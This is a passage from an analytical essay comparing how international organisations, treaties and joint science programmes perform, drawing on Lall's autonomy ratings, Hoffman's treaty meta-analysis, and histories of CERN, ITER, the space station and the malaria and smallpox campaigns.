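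Briggs did not test the finding about managers' records or the one about policy scores. Public policy scores are available only from 2005, and only 7% of the projects started in that year or later. The evidence on managers therefore comes mainly from two development banks that do similar work for governments. Applying it to weapons inspectors or asteroid scientists would be speculative, especially since even surgeons lose part of their advantage when they work in another hospital.

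### The closure of USAID

Honig ranked USAID 30th out of 33 agencies for autonomy. One senior official told Honig that the agency had been "under siege" from a hostile Congress for over thirty years. USAID had about 200 standard indicators for reporting its results, down from 500. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the agency and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department.

Decades of reporting did not protect USAID from closure. Its record may still have played a part, because politicians who thought its work was poor could also have wanted to close it. They could not have settled whether its work was poor by comparing ratings, because USAID was not among the nine agencies in Honig's data, and the ratings would not have shown how much good it did.

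DFID had seemed much more secure. It ranked second for autonomy, and Honig described its budget as stable and its support in parliament as strong, but the British government merged it into the Foreign Office in 2020. Anyone choosing an organisation to manage a risk for fifty years has to judge whether governments will keep it open that long, which neither good ratings nor initial political support can guarantee.

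## Comparisons of international organisations and treaties

The United States and Britain could each close an aid agency because each controlled its agency alone. No single government can close an international organisation, but members can withhold its funding, block its decisions or use it for their own ends. Many plans for managing worldwide risks rely on such organisations or on treaties, and researchers have compared large numbers of both. The political scientist Ranjit Lall found that organisations did better when governments had less control over them. A team led by Steven Hoffman, who studies global health law, found that most kinds of treaty had no measurable effect, and that the only design feature that seemed to help was a way to punish states that broke them.

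### Ratings of 54 institutions

Donor governments grade the international institutions they fund. *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023) compiles the grades that Australia, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and a network of 18 donor countries gave to 54 institutions between 2008 and 2018. The grades cover results, finances, strategy and the use of evidence about past performance. The World Bank ranked highest, while the UN's disaster-risk office, whose work is closer to global catastrophes than most, was among the bottom five.

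Lall wanted to know whether the better-rated institutions had more policy autonomy, meaning that their officials could choose which problems to work on, and how, without interference from states. No existing data covered all these institutions, so Lall surveyed senior officials at every one of them. The resulting score runs from 0 to 6:

autonomy = proposes policies + drafts budget + sets agenda + (voting rule × equal votes) + outside contributions + own earnings

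Each of the first three terms is 1 if the staff do that job and 0 otherwise. The voting rule scores 1 for a simple majority, 0.5 for a larger majority and 0 for unanimity, which gives every state a veto. The last two terms are the share of contributions from non-state sources and the share of income the institution earns itself.

Lall then scored the same features from each institution's written rules and found almost no correlation between the autonomy granted in those rules and autonomy in practice. In nearly half of the institutions, at least one governing body was supposed to decide by majority vote but actually decided by consensus.

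Only autonomy in practice was associated with better ratings. An increase of one standard deviation, or about one point on the scale, was associated with a move from the median rating to the 74th percentile, compared with only the 52nd for an equivalent increase in autonomy on paper.

### Why written rules may not protect an organisation

Lall's explanation is that states' interests change once an organisation exists. When states are setting it up, they all gain from committing to a common goal, but later each can gain by using the organisation for its own purposes. A country can protect its central bank from politicians by law, but no court can make states respect an international organisation's charter. Founders also cannot foresee which decisions will threaten their interests, so they may grant freedoms that they later take back informally.

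*Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) gives the example of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency for farming and food. Under its constitution, the director-general is supposed to propose policies, and members can decide most matters by majority vote. In practice, committees of state delegates propose the policies and members decide by consensus. Large food producers vetoed the staff's plans for an emergency food reserve because they feared it would lower prices.

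The World Food Programme, which delivers food aid, also began with a good deal of formal freedom, but kept it. During the Cold War its staff won approval for projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies, although the United States, its largest donor, opposed the projects.

These projects suggest that written rules matter more than Lall claims. In most of these cases, the United States chose not to block the project because it expected to lose a majority vote, so the voting rule protected the staff even when nobody used it.

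In Lall's theory, autonomy comes mainly from an organisation's work and its friends. Some tasks are hard for states to watch, because they happen far from headquarters or need expertise that delegates lack. Lall estimated how much higher or lower an institution's autonomy score was if it performed each of six tasks:

| Task | Can states watch it easily? | Difference in autonomy score |
|---|---|---|
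| Designing policies and programmes | No | +1.2 |
| Running field operations | No | +1.1 |
| Allocating money or goods | No | +0.5 |
| Training and advising governments | Yes | −0.2 |
| Monitoring whether states comply | Yes | −0.4 |
| Helping states reach agreements | Yes | −1.1 |

The estimates for training and monitoring were too imprecise to rule out chance.

Alliances with charities, companies and other international bodies were also associated with more autonomy. Such partners can supply money and expertise and lobby governments at home. One official told Lall that pressure from charities such as CARE and Save the Children had helped end American opposition to buying food aid in or near the countries that needed it. Lall measured alliances by their number, the share that involved real joint work and the variety of partners. The data came from the institutions' own websites, so an institution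 with good publicity may look better connected than it is.

If Lall is right, a new body to restrain a dangerous technology would start at a disadvantage, because much of its work would be helping states reach agreements and monitoring compliance. But none of the 54 institutions was a weapons inspectorate. Inspectors inside a nuclear plant may know much more than the delegates who oversee them, which would make their work harder to control than Lall's category suggests.

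### Whether autonomy causes good performance

States have less reason to interfere with an institution that works well, so good performance could also lead to autonomy. To allow for this, Lall used two equations:

rating = a + b × autonomy + controls + error

autonomy = c + d × rating + e × tasks + f × alliances + controls + error

An ordinary regression would mix the effect of autonomy on ratings with the effect of ratings on autonomy. To separate them, Lall predicted each institution's autonomy from its tasks, alliances, age and other features that the ratings supposedly did not influence, then used this prediction in place of the actual autonomy score. The new estimate of autonomy's effect on ratings, which should exclude the reverse effect, was larger than before. A one-standard-deviation increase in autonomy raised an institution's rating from the middle to the 86th percentile.

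Lall concludes that autonomy affects performance more than performance affects autonomy. The effect of autonomy on performance was more consistent, since it was statistically significant for five of the six sets of ratings, while only eight of the 21 estimates of the reverse effect were significant. But the reverse effect was larger on average. Raising an institution's rating by one standard deviation raised its autonomy by slightly more than one standard deviation, while the same increase in autonomy raised its rating by about three quarters of one.

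The method also assumes that tasks and alliances affect ratings only through autonomy. This is doubtful for tasks, because an institution that delivers vaccines can count them, while one that helps states negotiate has little to count. Donors might rate the first more highly even if both had the same autonomy. Alliances can also improve results directly if partners provide staff and equipment. Lall acknowledged this in 2017 and used the technical difficulty of an institution's work instead of alliances in that year's version of the test.

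The book's conclusions held when Lall left out alliances, and also when the analysis used only features that came directly from an institution's design. The second check is weak because formal design hardly predicted practical autonomy in Lall's data. A better test would follow the same institutions as they gained or lost autonomy, but their autonomy scores changed too little over the period.

### Four health organisations in Geneva

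Lall also compared pairs and groups of similar institutions to see how autonomy developed and how officials used it. One group is the WHO; UNAIDS, which coordinates the UN's work on HIV; Gavi, which funds vaccination in poorer countries; and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. All four are based in Geneva, work worldwide and answer to boards of 28 to 38 members. Yet by average rating, Gavi ranked third of the 54 institutions, the Global Fund tenth, UNAIDS 25th and the WHO 43rd.

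Lall attributes the difference to autonomy. The WHO works closely with governments to build consensus, monitor treaties and give technical advice. UNAIDS coordinates other organisations and helps countries build their own capacity. Governments could easily watch both, and neither had partners strong enough to defend it. Gavi and the Global Fund choose large health programmes to finance, which takes local information and expertise that government delegates usually lack, and they work closely with charities and UN agencies. Lall argues that this gave their staff room to put money where it would do the most good, and that their success then made governments less inclined to interfere.

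The comparison understates the differences between the four organisations. Lall counts each as working in one policy area, health, but the WHO's responsibilities range from cancer to outbreaks, while Gavi concentrates on vaccines, whose benefits researchers have already established. The WHO's best-known success, the eradication of smallpox, came from a campaign with a single target. Gavi and the Global Fund also have companies and civil society groups as members alongside states. These organisations may do well because donors gave them narrow, measurable jobs, with autonomy contributing little.

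The ratings also do not divide as neatly as the theory predicts. UNAIDS had little autonomy but was in the top half of the table, and Australia rated it slightly above the Global Fund.

### How far to trust the donors

The ratings are opinions, although donors checked them against documents and statistics. Lall is reassured that the six sets broadly agree, with an average correlation of 0.49. But the sets were not independent, because Danish and Dutch officials drew on the British evaluation and on surveys by the donor network. The network's own ratings, which also drew on surveys of people in developing countries, had an average correlation of only 0.28 with the others.

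Donors may favour institutions they control. As Lall points out, this bias would work against the theory, because it would raise the ratings of institutions with little autonomy. A more serious problem is that institutions score higher on autonomy if they earn their own income, and most of those that earn more than half their income are development banks. If donors rate banks highly for some other reason, such as better-paid staff, autonomy will seem to matter more than it does. The results held with controls for membership of the World Bank's group and for work on economic development, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

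A 2024 review of Lall's book, also titled *Making International Institutions Work*, argues that Lall pays too little attention to differences between officials. Some bureaucracies are ambitious and seek out allies, while others seem resigned to their fate, and institutions with similar autonomy can perform very differently. Lall's figures support this: autonomy and the main controls together explained only 36% of the variation in average ratings. A government that set up a new autonomous body would still have to recruit people who wanted to use that autonomy.

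### Decisions and survival

Formal rules look more important in research that counts decisions. In *Decision-making in international organizations* (2021), Sommerer, Tallberg and colleagues studied the output of 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. Output grew faster in organisations whose members could decide by majority vote. Delegating authority to an organisation's own bodies helped more when charities, companies and other outside groups had better access.

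This does not contradict Lall, because a majority rule can help an organisation pass more resolutions without making any of them effective. But speed matters in itself in an emergency. If one state can delay a declaration that a new virus is dangerous, the quality of the eventual declaration may hardly matter.

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray judged that only about half of the international economic organisations she examined were actively working towards their goals. More than a third were "zombies", which still operated but made little progress, and the rest were effectively dead. Organisations were more likely to stay active if their staff had autonomy and if they could attract talented people, which fits Lall's theory.

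An organisation's age is therefore weak evidence of its usefulness. Zombies are also probably scarce in Lall's data, because donors mainly rated institutions they had given substantial sums to. The 54 institutions are a fairly successful group, and the traits that distinguish the best of them may differ from those that keep an organisation from becoming a zombie.

### Which treaties had their intended effects

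For a 2022 review, Hoffman and colleagues searched 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. One of the researchers explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that they found 224 such studies, 82 of which gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, which combines results statistically.

Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. The worst results came from studies that linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring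 them.

That title overstates the evidence. Poirier and Hoffman themselves say that many of these treaties either did not work or had not been studied rigorously enough. An average can also hide a great success, such as the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

The researchers' method of combining the studies may have favoured trade. To compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, they converted each result to a z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error. A 2% improvement with a standard error of 0.5 points would score 4, while a 20% improvement with a standard error of 15 points would score only 1.3. Economists have detailed trade figures for many countries and years, so even a small effect of a trade treaty can produce a high score, whereas researchers who study arms control have far fewer cases.

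Some treaties also address harder problems than others. Both sides of a trade agreement can gain at once from lower tariffs, and each can retaliate if the other cheats. A government that mistreats its own citizens gives other governments no such direct reason to respond.

Even a treaty that recommends the right policies may not lead states to adopt them. Earlier research had shown that tobacco control measures such as taxes and smoking bans worked. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* examined whether adopting a global treaty had made a difference, and found no sign that global cigarette consumption fell faster afterwards.

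### Punishment, inspection and publicity

Hoffman's team compared four kinds of mechanism for holding states to their promises in treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results.

The researchers planned to examine enforcement before they saw the results, which makes it less likely that they went looking for a striking pattern. But their published plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, defined enforcement broadly enough to include "naming and shaming", which is closer to transparency than to sanctions. The finding could also be due to chance, since even if none of the four mechanisms worked, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one statistically significant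 result.

Selection is a more serious problem, as it is with inspections, because states probably accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply. Adding sanctions to a treaty that states dislike might strengthen it, but it might also deter them from joining. The analysis covered only concluded treaties, so it could not count proposed treaties that failed because someone insisted on sanctions.

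Inspections may still be useful despite the poor results for oversight. Inspectors can discover violations, but somebody else has to act on them, so inspections may achieve little in treaties with no penalties. Where there are sanctions but no inspections, states can escape punishment by hiding what they do. A comparison that assesses each mechanism separately can easily miss the benefit of having both.

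Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because negotiators water down the text until everyone can accept it. Both findings are discouraging for the Pandemic Agreement. Hoffman urged countries to include enforcement if they wanted the agreement to matter, but the version they adopted gives the WHO no power to punish them.

Most surprisingly, studies found the largest effects when states signed a treaty, much smaller ones when they ratified it, and none when it came into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that treaties work more by changing what governments consider normal than by creating legal obligations. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change their behaviour, in which case the improvement would have come anyway.

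### Freedom from states and power over states

Lall's results seem to favour organisations that are free from state control, and Hoffman's seem to favour treaties that constrain what states do. An institution can have either feature without the other. Gavi's staff have considerable freedom but cannot punish a government. The World Trade Organization has a small secretariat that depends heavily on its members, yet its rules allow a country to impose trade sanctions on another that breaks them.

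The two lines of research also measure success differently. The donors in Lall's study judged whether an organisation was doing its job well, while the treaty studies measured real-world changes, such as more trade or less child labour. An inspectorate could be rated excellent for careful, economical work under a treaty that changed nobody's behaviour, and a treaty might hold because its members feared one another, even if its secretariat performed badly.

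Lall's theory is nevertheless a reason for caution about enforcement clauses, because they too are formal rules that states can disable. The World Trade Organization's appeal court stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A country that lost a dispute could then avoid a binding ruling by appealing, because the court could not hear the appeal.

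A government designing a body to restrain a dangerous technology would want inspectors whom no state could direct and penalties that no state could veto. The major powers would have to agree to both, although they have the most to lose from either. Neither dataset is much use for judging whether such a body would work if they did agree, because Lall's contains no weapons inspectorate and few of the treaty studies concern security.

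## Histories of joint science and space programmes

Large datasets leave out many kinds of organisation, so people who propose a new international body often argue from one famous example. A common choice is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which has inspired proposals for a "CERN for AI". Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and in 2012 its physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle they had sought for decades.

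Famous successes are a biased sample, because fewer historians study projects that failed and hardly any study those that never got past a committee. Suppose 90% of all joint projects have an energetic founder. If founders make no difference, about 90% of the successes will have one too, and a reader who knows only the successes may conclude that founders are essential.

Comparing a success with a similar failure reduces this problem. But the two projects usually differ in several ways, so a single pair cannot show which difference mattered. Pairs are more useful for showing that a feature isn't essential, because a project succeeded without it, or isn't enough, because a project failed despite having it.

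### Two colliders

In the 1980s, physicists in Europe and the United States each planned a huge machine for smashing protons together. Congress cancelled the American one, the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), in October 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion (Riordan 2016, *A bridge too far*). CERN's member states approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) 14 months later. It started up in September 2008, broke down after nine days, and was out of action for more than a year. Physicists later used it to discover the Higgs boson.

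CERN already had a tunnel from an earlier collider. According to Physics World, physicists began research with that machine in 1989 while engineers developed magnets for the next one. The extra time allowed CERN to use an advanced magnet design that the SSC's designers had rejected as too risky. The Americans had to dig a much longer tunnel at a new site in Texas, develop their magnets and recruit staff all at once.

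The planners of the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC) could have chosen an easier project. The SSC's planned collision energy was nearly three times that of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Riordan argues that politics influenced that choice more than physics did, because the Europeans could eventually put a powerful collider in their existing tunnel. The US government also chose a site in Texas over Fermilab, near Chicago, which already had a large accelerator and experienced staff.

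The new organisation struggled to manage the work. Physics World describes a clash between academic physicists with little project management experience and engineers used to military contracts. The estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion in 1993. According to Riordan, opponents in Congress often pointed out that the laboratory had no fully validated system for tracking its costs and schedule.

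The LHC also had cost problems, as Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb acknowledge, but CERN had more ways to survive them. A treaty commits its members to pay shares tied to their national incomes, and they have sometimes adjusted these when one member was short of money. When CERN found in 2001 that the LHC would cost several hundred million Swiss francs more than planned, it delayed the machine and borrowed. The SSC, by contrast, needed Congress to approve its funding every year. Womersley (2019) argues in *Building scientific resilience* that large projects need treaties because each contributor wants assurance that the others will not back out.

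CERN also limited what it had to pay for. Its central budget covered the collider, while groups of universities and research agencies raised most of the money for the detectors that record the collisions. CERN capped the cost of each of the two largest detectors at 475 million Swiss francs, and their builders gave up some features to save money.

The SSC and the LHC also differed in their terms for foreign partners. The Reagan administration had presented the SSC as a way to restore American leadership in physics, so other countries could join only as junior partners. Riordan thinks this made it harder to recruit them later. CERN's members had owned the laboratory together from the start, and non-members could contribute to the LHC, as the United States did when it agreed in 1997 to provide $531 million.

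Foreign partners may have saved the planned American space station, which, like the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), was expensive and late. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 against cancelling the station. The next day it voted 280 to 150 against the SSC. The United States already had agreements on the station with Europe, Japan and Canada, and was negotiating to bring in Russia. But the station also had contractors in more states than the SSC, which gave more members of Congress a reason to protect it.

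CERN had the advantage in its site, staff, funding, partners and political support, so comparing the projects cannot show how much each one mattered. I would put most weight on the existing site, because it left CERN with less to do, and on the stable funding, because it gave CERN time to recover from mistakes.

### ITER and contributions in kind

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has had much more trouble than the LHC. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Europe pays almost half of the construction costs and the other six split the rest equally, according to ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026).

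CERN's members mainly pay cash to a laboratory that decides how to spend it. ITER's members mostly contribute in kind, making parts at home and shipping them to France. Nuclear Engineering International reported that nine-tenths of contributions would come as finished components, systems or buildings. *Progress of ITER and its importance for fusion development* (Barabaschi, 2025) describes this arrangement for the divertor, a heat-resistant structure at the bottom of the reactor. Japan makes its outer targets, Russia its domes, and Europe its inner targets and the bodies that hold these parts. A Chinese-led group then assembles them.

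ITER's members accept the complicated division of manufacturing among them partly because their own companies learn to make the parts. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of one kind of superconducting wire. Six members set up production for ITER, and output reached 100 tonnes a year. A single buyer could probably have used fewer factories, but governments would then have had less reason to contribute.

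ITER's reactor is assembled from parts made on different continents. Some sections of the reactor vessel had edges outside the permitted tolerances, and cooling pipes on its thermal shield cracked. A laboratory that buys its own parts can also receive faulty ones, but ITER's central staff have less control over manufacturers than such a laboratory would, because the members' own agencies sign the contracts.

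Contributions in kind also make the total cost almost impossible to know. According to ITER Organization's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation*, an official account of a July 2024 press conference, most members do not have to publish what their parts cost. ITER credits each part at an agreed value in its own unit of account, whatever the member spends on it. Measured by these credited values, the balance has shifted towards cash as assembly has advanced. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) lists contributions of €386 million in cash and €216 million in kind for the year.

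The project has repeatedly postponed its main dates:

| Plan | First operation | Full magnetic energy | Start of operation with deuterium-tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 | – | 2026 |
| 2010 | 2019 | – | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2033 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2036 | 2039 |

The original and 2010 dates come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*, and the others from ITER Organization (2024). The first column makes the latest delay look longer than it is, because the 2016 plan began with a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the 2024 plan begins with 27 months of research. Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, expects the reactor to reach its target of tenfold power gain in 2044. In its June 2026 statement, the ITER Council gave no new dates and said work was continuing under the 2024 plan.

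The July 2024 account put the extra cost to the central organisation at €5 billion, a figure members were still reviewing, and gave no total. In 2001 planners had estimated €5.9 billion for all construction, including €2.7 billion from Europe (Research Professional News, 2017). *Brussels bets on fusion power* (Feore, 2026) reports that EU auditors now put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion. The early estimate used older prices and left out running costs, so the real increase is smaller than these figures suggest. The European Court of Auditors also found that the agency managing Europe's share had still based its 2023 cost estimate on the 2016 plan, which made the estimate much too low.

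ITER has recently done better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules in July 2026, almost six months early. Barabaschi writes that assembling and installing a module took 18 months in 2021 but 6.5 months for one of those finished in 2025. The speed-up looks like learning from repetition, although the team also bought better equipment. The sixth module was early against a plan that management rewrote in 2024, which is weaker evidence of good performance than being early against the original plan.

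ITER's delays had other causes besides contributions in kind. ITER was a new organisation building the first reactor of its kind, whereas CERN was building another machine of a familiar type. ITER also has to satisfy a nuclear regulator, which briefly halted assembly in 2022 over radiation shielding, according to Physics World. The LHC's detectors also contained parts from institutes in many countries, and they worked very well. Still, the comparison suggests that a project relying on parts from many governments needs a central organisation strong enough to make them fit together.

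Contributions in kind may also make a partnership harder to break up. CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024, after the invasion of Ukraine. But Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia was still part of ITER in September 2026, despite EU sanctions. Russia had never been a member state of CERN, which made the break easier, but it is a full member of ITER and makes parts that the reactor needs.

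### CERN's attempt at fusion

Decades before ITER, CERN considered working on fusion. The episode is an unusually direct test of whether an organisation that does one job well can take on a related one. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) reconstructs the episode from archives.

In 1958 CERN's first large accelerator was about two years from completion, and managers feared that their best engineers would leave once it was finished. Fusion research looked like suitable work for them. It involved trying to hold plasma, a hot ionised gas, in strong magnetic fields, and some CERN staff already studied plasma for use in accelerators. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were about to release much of their secret fusion research. Euratom, the new nuclear agency of six European countries, had a large budget and wanted to work with CERN.

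John Adams, the British head of CERN's accelerator division, and Cornelis Bakker, its director-general, agreed with a Euratom official to propose a joint study group that would, among other things, advise on whether Europe should have a fusion centre. In June the countries outside Euratom blocked the plan in CERN's Council. British delegates then offered a weaker version, which the Council accepted. The group would only review the field, without doing research or making binding recommendations, and Euratom could send observers but would not be a partner.

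Britain had the most advanced fusion research in Western Europe and did not want to share too much of it. A week after the Council's decision, Britain signed a defence agreement with the United States that restored their nuclear cooperation. An adviser to the British delegation privately admitted that others could see its efforts as "sabotage" of French and Italian interests.

The study group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959, and its report did not recommend a joint laboratory. CERN soon gave up its own plasma work. Adams kept the meetings going until 1964, but described the group as "more or less a private club". By then Adams was running Culham, a new British fusion laboratory.

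CERN had the same members, leaders and voting rules for fusion as for particle physics. The main difference was that fusion had possible military and commercial uses, so a country that was ahead could lose by sharing. Dangerous technologies usually have such uses too. A government that proposes a "CERN" for one of them should therefore expect the kind of opposition CERN met over fusion, despite CERN's success in particle physics.

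The test has limits. CERN was only four years old and had not finished its main accelerator, so it had little record to transfer. The Council never let it build a fusion machine, so we don't know whether its engineers could have built one. Some objections were also unrelated to rivalry. Werner Heisenberg, the German representative on its scientific committee, warned that plasma physics would need an expensive new machine, and Scandinavian scientists feared that fusion would take resources from particle physics.

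A joint laboratory may also have been premature. At a conference in September 1958, fusion researchers realised that they had been far too optimistic about a quick breakthrough. They did not know which type of machine would work, and Hof thinks the group helped them to test several competing designs. Once researchers needed a machine too large for one country's budget, European governments built one together, the Joint European Torus (JET), which began operating at Culham in 1983. Adams, who had returned to lead CERN, helped to secure JET's approval, and Adams's deputy became its director. CERN's experience eventually carried over through its people, after governments had decided to cooperate.

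JET had a host laboratory and got most of its money from a common European budget. That fits the idea that CERN's arrangements work better than ITER's, though JET was a much smaller machine than ITER.

### The International Space Station

The International Space Station is the best-known joint project between rivals. The United States, Russia, Europe, Japan and Canada supplied its parts, and crews have lived there continuously since November 2000. Each partner mostly pays for its own hardware, and the partners settle many shared costs by exchanging services.

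Like ITER, the station was delayed when one partner fell behind. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and launched the module with the first crew's living quarters more than two years late. No long-term crew could move in until it arrived. President Reagan had asked NASA in 1984 to build a station within a decade, but the partners did not finish the main assembly until 2011.

Mutual dependence has also held the partnership together. Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps the station in orbit, while American solar panels supply much of the Russian section's electricity. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the head of its space agency announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Russia later committed to staying until 2028, and the other partners have committed to staying until 2030.

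The partners also exchange seats on their spacecraft, so that people trained on both sections are on board even if one type cannot fly. This proved useful in January 2026, when a medical problem forced four of the crew to return early. One American and two Russians ran the station for about a month until replacements arrived. Ageing is now a greater technical threat to the station than politics, and crews have spent years dealing with air leaks in the Russian section.

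The United States invited Russia to join the International Space Station partly to keep Russian rocket engineers in civilian work and to limit Russian exports of missile technology. In 1993, while the two governments were discussing the station, Russia agreed to cut back a sale of rocket technology to India. But Congress came to believe that Russian organisations were helping Iran with missiles, and in 2000 it restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station. Cooperation on the station also did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The station's record is strong evidence that rivals can operate a machine together, but much weaker evidence that doing so changes how they behave elsewhere.

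### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon, were national programmes that each had one technical goal and enough money to pursue it quickly. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in 1940s dollars, and at Apollo's peak NASA received more than 4% of federal spending. General Leslie Groves could direct the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories, and NASA's leaders had authority over Apollo.

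Groves also funded several approaches at once because nobody knew which would work, whereas an organisation with a smaller budget would have had to pick one. When scientists discovered in 1944 that their simplest bomb design would fail with plutonium, a team was already working on another.

The Soviet Moon programme is a useful comparison for Apollo. Rival design bureaux competed for resources and argued over engines, and the rocket meant to carry cosmonauts to the Moon failed in all four of its test flights. The programme also started later than Apollo, had less money and lost its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, in 1966. Divided authority probably hurt the programme, but the comparison cannot show how much.

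Neither American programme needed its opponent's consent. After the war, some of the scientists who had built the bomb helped design a plan for international control of atomic energy. Their technical knowledge was excellent, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. The scientists' success in building the bomb gave them no way to make either government compromise.

### Features that might transfer

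Several features recur in these histories, but some rest on a single case:

| Feature | Evidence for it | Reason for doubt | Use in restraining or persuading others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing site and staff | LHC, JET | The Manhattan Project and Apollo built major new sites | Experienced staff would help |
| Funding that does not depend on a yearly vote | LHC; single case | Apollo and the space station survived yearly votes | Useful, since restraint may anger funders |
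| One authority over the design | Manhattan Project, Apollo | LHC detector teams were loose partnerships | None where states must consent |
| Several methods at once | Manhattan Project; single case | Very expensive | Little; mainly for building devices |
| Building in stages | LHC; single case | CERN had other advantages | Possible in treaties, but untested here |
| Partners who need each other's parts | Space station, ITER | Both were very late | Possible, if cheating means losing something valuable |
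| Little military or commercial value | CERN and its fusion group; single pair | Fusion was also scientifically immature | None, since designers cannot choose this |

The funding rule is probably the easiest of these for a body that restrains governments to copy. An inspectorate whose members owe fixed contributions under a treaty is harder to punish for an unwelcome report than one that has to ask for money every year. Members can still refuse to pay, as some do at the UN, so the treaty would need a penalty they take seriously.

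Mutual dependence is more promising but harder to arrange. Russia and the United States each relied every day on the other to run its part of the space station, whereas a country that secretly develops a weapon may lose nothing until someone catches it. Designers could tie membership to a benefit such as access to a shared laboratory, but they would still need a way to detect cheating. A state that could build its own laboratory would also have less to lose.

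## Histories of programmes against disease, ozone loss and asteroids

A few programmes have tried to reduce a hazard that threatened much of the world, whereas joint laboratories and space stations mostly produce knowledge or machines. Some of these programmes worked, and they are the closest cases there are to success against a global catastrophic risk. Smallpox no longer exists outside laboratories, the ozone layer is recovering, and astronomers have found nearly all of the largest asteroids that pass near Earth.

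These histories also allow comparisons between cases where much the same organisation or group of governments worked on two similar problems and got different results. The WHO eradicated smallpox but failed to eradicate malaria, and the governments that protected the ozone layer did far less about greenhouse gases. The general quality of the organisation can't explain such a difference, so either one problem was easier or people approached it better.

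### Malaria and smallpox

The WHO's member states launched the Global Malaria Eradication Programme in 1955. Its workers sprayed the inside walls of houses with DDT, an insecticide that kept killing mosquitoes for six months or more. In early trials, spraying had stopped transmission, and malaria did not always return after the spraying ended.

*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) reports that the programme's leaders believed they already had all the knowledge they needed. They considered further research unnecessary and tried to prevent local departures from the central plan. Only countries that adopted the WHO's goal and methods could get international money. Countries gave up older measures such as draining marshes. The WHO trained new staff, partly because experienced malaria specialists kept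 wanting to adapt the plan to local conditions.

Leaders of the WHO's malaria eradication programme were slow to recognise its problems. Mosquitoes in Greece were resistant to DDT as early as 1951. By 1960 researchers had confirmed that some malaria parasites could survive the important drug chloroquine, but the programme's leaders still expected spraying to stop transmission. In southern Mexico, mosquitoes learned to avoid the insecticide. Nobody knew how to end transmission in tropical Africa, as critics had pointed out in 1955. In 1969 the WHO's assembly accepted that eradication was not feasible everywhere in the short term.

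The same assembly had resolved in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, but the disease was still endemic in 31 countries when the WHO began an intensified campaign in 1967. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The two programmes differed in almost every way that might matter:

| | Malaria, 1955–1969 | Smallpox, 1967–1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Through mosquitoes | From person to person, with no animal host |
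| Main tool | Insecticide, sprayed once or twice a year | A vaccine that protected for years after one dose |
| Finding cases | Needs a blood test, and many carriers feel well | Most patients had an obvious rash |
| Freedom of local staff | Little, because the WHO wanted one plan everywhere | Considerable, and countries tried different methods |
| Leadership | Field scientists became managers of a fixed plan | Donald Henderson's team, which worked closely with staff in the field |
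| International money | The United States gave over 85% of a special fund, then stopped in 1963 | About $7.7 million a year, including donated vaccine |

Cohen (2019), in *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, reviewed 118 publications to see what malaria programmes could learn from smallpox. The WHO first advised countries to vaccinate 80% of their people against smallpox, then 100%. As evidence came in, it instead told them to search for outbreaks and concentrate vaccination there. Many countries resisted the new method even though it was more efficient.

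The campaign also improved its tools as it went. When the WHO first tested batches of smallpox vaccine from more than 40 countries, fewer than 10% were acceptable. It wrote simple production manuals, sent consultants to laboratories and had two reference centres test the vaccine they produced. The share that met its standards rose to 31% in 1967, 76% in 1972 and 96% in 1976. A private company developed a cheap forked needle that made vaccination simpler, and waived its patent costs for manufacturers who supplied the WHO.

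Smallpox was eradicated on a fairly small budget. Henderson said that most affected countries spent little more on eradicating the disease than they had already been spending on controlling it. Cohen puts the international contribution at $30 million to $50 million a year in today's money, compared with the roughly $2 billion a year that donors now give to malaria programmes. Small sums that staff could spend freely made a large difference. In the Indian state of Bihar, vehicles often went without repairs because staff feared having to answer for the cost. Henderson considered giving team leaders cash advances, and letting them hand in receipts later, one of the campaign's most important reforms.

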